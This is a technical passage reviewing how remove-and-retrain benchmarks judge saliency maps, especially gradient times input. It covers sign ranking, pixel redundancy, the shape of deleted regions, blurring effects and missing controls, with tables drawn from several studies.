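Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by their signed scores, so they deleted the most positive pixels first and the most negative last. Suppose six pixels score 5, 3, 1, −1, −3 and −5. Deleting five of them leaves the pixel with −5, which is one of the two most important if importance is measured by absolute value. If the scores are spread symmetrically around zero, deleting 90% of the pixels leaves 10% that are all in the top 20% by absolute value. The retrained classifier may then be learning from some of the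 pixels to which the original was most sensitive.

Squaring the scores before ranking, which has the same effect as taking absolute values, removes this problem. It lifted all three basic methods slightly above random deletion. Hooker and colleagues concluded that a score's size may indicate far more about a pixel's importance than its sign does. The gain was small, though, so the signs don't explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did so much better.

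They also ran the opposite experiment, keeping the top-ranked pixels and deleting the rest. Comparing the two experiments shows how useful the pixels at each end of a ranking are. These are ImageNet accuracies, in percent, for classifiers that saw only a tenth of the pixels.

| Ranking | Highest-ranked tenth kept | Lowest-ranked tenth kept |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.60 | 63.53 |
| Sobel filter | 65.79 | 65.94 |
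| Plain gradient | 67.63 | 66.75 |
| Integrated gradients | 70.38 | 68.20 |
| Guided backpropagation | 71.03 | 70.38 |

For all three saliency methods, the top and bottom tenths of pixels were each more useful than a random tenth, as expected if strongly negative pixels matter about as much as strongly positive ones. Calling the integrated gradients map "worse than random" is misleading, because a classifier trained on its top tenth scored almost seven points higher than one trained on a random tenth.

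The positions of the kept pixels may also help the new classifier. The tenth that the Sobel filter ranks lowest comes from the flattest parts of the photograph, which should not be especially informative. Yet keeping those pixels gave better results than keeping a random tenth, possibly because their positions show the classifier where the edges are not. The same effect could explain some of the saliency methods' advantage at both ends of their rankings.

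### Direct results for gradient times input

Kim and colleagues did include gradient times input. They replaced CIFAR-10 pixels with a constant value and trained three small convolutional networks for each method and fraction of pixels. They scored the deletion test by the area under the accuracy curve and the test that keeps the top pixels by the area above it, so lower is better in both columns.

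| Ranking | Multiplies by the input or its difference from a baseline | Top pixels deleted | Top pixels kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectified Gradient | Yes | 0.5385 | 0.3382 |
| Gradient times input | Yes | 0.5408 | 0.4176 |
| Integrated gradients | Yes | 0.5428 | 0.4185 |
| Guided backpropagation | No | 0.5504 | 0.4270 |
| DeepLIFT | Yes | 0.5519 | 0.3928 |
| SmoothGrad | No | 0.5536 | 0.4444 |
| Random | No | 0.5562 | 0.4438 |
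| Plain gradient | No | 0.5568 | 0.4455 |

Gradient times input beat random deletion by only 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points of accuracy averaged over the curve. The whole column spans only 0.018. Kim and colleagues gave no error bars, and with three networks per setting, some of the ranking may be due to chance.

They also set the low scores in the competing maps to zero, as in their patch test. This left pixels tied at zero, so when they deleted larger fractions of the pixels, some of the deletions depended on how the software ordered the ties.

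Gradient times input did better than the plain gradient on both tests, and the four methods that multiply by the input ranked first to fourth when the top pixels were kept. This pattern could mean that contributions rank pixels better than sensitivities do, but it would also appear if pixel values alone were a fairly good guide to which pixels to keep. The pixel values ran from −1 to 1, so multiplying by the input gives more weight to very dark and very bright pixels than to mid-grey ones, whatever the network has learned.

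A second direct test was less favourable. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2019) ran the deletion benchmark in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning*, using a small residual network on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on Birdsnap, again with three networks per setting. After they deleted the half of the pixels that gradient times input ranked highest, the main features of the object were still visible, and the retrained classifiers could still recognise the images. The plain gradient and integrated gradients had the same weakness, but Grad-CAM did significantly better.

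Khakzar and colleagues also thought the maps from gradient times input and integrated gradients looked like a combination of the plain gradient and the photograph, possibly because the input term dominates. This is a judgement about appearance that the retraining results don't test. The plain gradient also left the object visible, even though it has no input term.

Their own method gives some indirect support for multiplying the gradient by the input. For each image, it scores every hidden unit by the size of its activity times the derivative of the output with respect to that activity, which is the gradient times input formula applied inside the network. It then switches off the lowest-scoring units and takes an ordinary gradient map of the remaining network. In a ResNet-50, switching off about 70% of the units changed the output by only about 15%, so the formula was quite good at finding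 units the network didn't need. The resulting pixel maps did much better on the benchmark than those of the unaltered network. However, a hidden unit's activity depends on what the network has learned and a pixel's value doesn't, so the formula could work well on units and still copy the photograph when applied to pixels.

### Keeping the sign of the pixel

The mixed results for the sign version of the product, which keeps the sign of each pixel value but not its size, come from DiffROAR. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* introduced this variant of the retraining benchmark. One group of new networks trains on images that keep only the top-ranked k% of pixels, and another on images that keep only the bottom-ranked k%. The score is the first group's accuracy minus the second's, averaged over five runs. A random ranking scores zero on average, and a negative score means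 the bottom-ranked pixels were more useful.

By the same arithmetic, the signed gradient in Hooker and colleagues' ImageNet experiment would score 67.63 − 66.75, or about 0.9 points, at a k of 10%. That is close to zero, even though the top and bottom tenths of the ranking were both more useful than a random tenth. A score near zero can therefore mean either that a ranking is no better than random or that the pixels at both ends are more useful than random ones by a similar amount.

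The sign version's random-level result on Fashion-MNIST is ambiguous for this reason. On CIFAR-10, the sign version beat the absolute gradient in an ordinary ResNet18, but the absolute gradient is a weak baseline there. With a ResNet-50, it had scored below zero on those images when they kept less than about 40% of their pixels, which means the pixels with the smallest derivatives were more useful than those with the largest.

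The sign version did better in networks trained to resist adversarial perturbations, which are tiny changes to an image designed to cause mistakes. Since the ranking formula was the same, the difference must come from the gradient. (One passage of the paper's appendix states that signed rankings fail for these robust networks as well, but the detailed results contradict it.)

The researchers did not test the full product alongside the sign version, so these results don't show how much the size of the pixel value adds or takes away. The sign matters only if some pixel values are negative after preprocessing. If they run from 0 to 1, the sign version is the same as the signed gradient except at pixels that are exactly zero.

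### A different network and spare copies of the evidence

These benchmarks all judge a map from one network by the accuracy of another, which is their most basic difficulty. Suppose the first classifier labels a photograph "gazelle" because of the grass, and an accurate map marks the grass. A new classifier trained with the grass deleted from every image can learn to recognise the animal and may lose no accuracy, in which case the accurate map gets a bad score. A map that wrongly marked the gazelle might score better if the animal is the more informative part of the picture.

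The DiffROAR paper calls retraining the method's major limitation, because it assumes that the new network learns the same features as the old one. The paper cites evidence that separately trained networks of the same design learn similar features, which makes the assumption more plausible. But deleting the features the old network relied on is the kind of change that could lead the new one to learn different features.

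Redundant pixels can make a correct map look wrong, even when the two networks would otherwise learn the same thing. If two pixels always have the same value and the first network uses only one of them, a correct map marks that one. When it is deleted, the retrained network uses the other and loses no accuracy. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged this problem, and they tested several fractions partly because they expected accuracy to drop sharply once the last copy of some evidence was gone. A network retrained on a random tenth of the pixels still reached 63.53% accuracy, which shows that photographs contain a lot of redundancy.

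They argued that a fall in accuracy is easier to interpret, because the deleted pixels were then very likely informative to the original network. This answer is inadequate because rankings differ both in how well they identify important pixels and in how the deleted pixels are arranged.

### The shape of the deleted region

In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) compared two ways of deleting pixels that use no network or saliency map. One removes single pixels at random, and the other removes a rectangular block at a random position. They trained new classifiers on CUB-200, a set of photographs of 200 bird species.

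| Share of pixels deleted | Accuracy, scattered pixels | Accuracy, one block |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.56% | 65.86% |
| 30% | 72.69% | 43.84% |
| 50% | 70.99% | 28.15% |
| 70% | 67.72% | 17.05% |
| 90% | 61.95% | 5.33% |

Removing a block of pixels also removes their similar neighbours, which scattered removal leaves behind. By the benchmark's standard, the random block is an excellent saliency map, although it contains no information about any network. Its accuracy of 5.33% is close to the best result that Hooker and colleagues got on Birdsnap, 5.20%, from a VarGrad version of guided backpropagation. The datasets differ, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but they show how far shape alone can lower the accuracy.

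Hooker and colleagues had noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels scattered over the image. When only the top-ranked tenth of pixels was kept in ImageNet photographs, accuracy was 63.25% with SmoothGrad-Squared, no better than with a random tenth, and only 53.38% with VarGrad. If these methods had simply found the most informative pixels, keeping those pixels should have raised accuracy. The results fit the explanation that both methods select compact patches, which are damaging to delete and, for the same reason, not very useful to keep.

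Song and colleagues turned this into a more general argument using information theory. Let X be the image, E the explanation method applied to the network, A its map, and Ã the same map after blurring. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the network. For a given image,

I(E; A | X) ≥ I(E; Ã | X)

where I stands for mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. A benchmark that rewards information about the network should therefore not prefer the blurred map. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CUB-200, it generally did. They blurred the maps of several methods, including gradient times input with squared scores, and the new classifiers usually became less accurate. Only Grad-CAM, whose maps are coarse to begin with, gave unclear results.

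The conclusion that blurring exposes a fault in the benchmark is somewhat too strong. If a map consists of each region's true importance plus random noise, averaging neighbouring scores ranks the regions more accurately even though it discards information, so some of the improvement could be real. This explanation doesn't apply to the random block, which has no true importance to recover.

Song and colleagues also measured each map's total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels, which is high for grainy maps. A linear fit to total variation accounted for 83% to 96% of the differences in accuracy between methods, depending on the dataset and the share of pixels deleted. That leaves little for the quality of the explanations to account for, although a correlation can't rule out that smoother methods also explain the model better.

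Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, found the same effect in their own method. Their method did slightly worse than Grad-CAM on CIFAR-10, and they suspected this was because Grad-CAM's maps are smooth. When they smoothed their own maps, the difference disappeared. With integrated gradients, by contrast, accuracy didn't fall until 70% of the pixels were removed.

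Gradient times input is at a disadvantage here because it inherits the gradient's graininess, so it should do only moderately well even if its scores correctly measure each pixel's contribution. It may have a small advantage over the plain gradient because it is slightly less grainy. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so multiplying by them gathers the large scores into bright or dark regions and makes the deletions a little more block-like. This could account for part of the product's lead in Kim and colleagues' results.

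Rong and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that the shape of the deleted region may also reveal the class to the new classifier, and they proposed a variant of the benchmark, remove-and-debias (ROAD), to reduce this effect. When Song and colleagues repeated their blurring experiment with ROAD, blurred maps again scored better. Even with ROAD, a compact hole destroys more of the picture than scattered holes do.

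### Ranking by pixel value alone

A score close to random does not prove imprinting, because the plain gradient has no input factor and also scores close to random. In Kim and colleagues' test, the scores for the gradient and the random ranking differed by only 0.0006.

*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* offers an explanation for the gradient's weakness that doesn't involve copying. It concludes that the gradient also marks places where the evidence would be in other images, which it calls feature leakage. In its test images, a handwritten 0 or 1 appeared at random in the top or bottom half, with a meaningless pattern in the other half. The networks were 99.99% accurate, yet their gradients marked both halves. When the digit was always at the top, the gradients marked only the digit. Integrated gradients behaved the same way. Because of this leakage, multiplying the gradient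 by a photograph could rank the pixels poorly even if the photograph added nothing misleading.

Nor would a purely imprinted map necessarily score like a random one. Suppose the prepared pixel values are spread evenly from −1 to 1 and the replacement value is zero. Deleting a pixel then changes it by exactly its own value, so the input factor is also the size of the change. If one deletes a fraction t of the pixels, starting with the largest absolute values, the share of the image's total squared variation that disappears is

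1 − (1 − t)³

while random deletion removes a share of t.

| Share of pixels deleted | Variation removed at random | Variation removed by pixel value |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 27% |
| 30% | 30% | 66% |
| 50% | 50% | 88% |
| 70% | 70% | 97% |

A ranking made without using the network would thus remove most of the picture's contrast early, and it might well beat random deletion. So a good score for gradient times input could partly result from imprinting.

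A map's score can also depend on the colour that replaces the highlighted pixels. In a white digit on a black background, with black coded as zero, the strokes have the largest pixel values. If the experimenter replaces them with mid-grey, the digit stays legible and the retrained classifier has little trouble, so the map would score very badly. The same map would score very well if the replacement were black, because the digit would vanish.

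In the DiffROAR experiments on CIFAR-10, using random noise instead of zeros did not change the results. But those experiments ranked pixels by the gradient alone, so they don't show that the choice is harmless when the ranking also depends on the pixel values.

The benchmark therefore needs a control that ranks pixels by the input factor alone, |x_i|, using the same replacement value and kind of classifier as for the product. A second useful control would multiply the photograph by random noise, which produces the grainy texture of a product map without any information from the network. All the rankings should use absolute values so that strongly negative pixels aren't ranked last. If gradient times input did no better than these controls, the gradient would be adding nothing the benchmark can detect. If it clearly did better, the advantage would have to come from the gradient, although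 the shape of the deleted regions would still need checking.

None of these retraining studies ran either control. Hooker and colleagues used random pixels and the Sobel filter, Song and colleagues used both of these and the random block, and Kim and colleagues used only random pixels. The DiffROAR experiments used a random ranking and a fixed ranking from a linear model's weights. The fixed ranking is the same for every image, so it can't imitate a copy of the photograph. The nearest equivalents come from tests without retraining. Clark and colleagues scored a copy of the image as if it were a saliency map, and Lucatelli and colleagues compared their scores with the size of the input.
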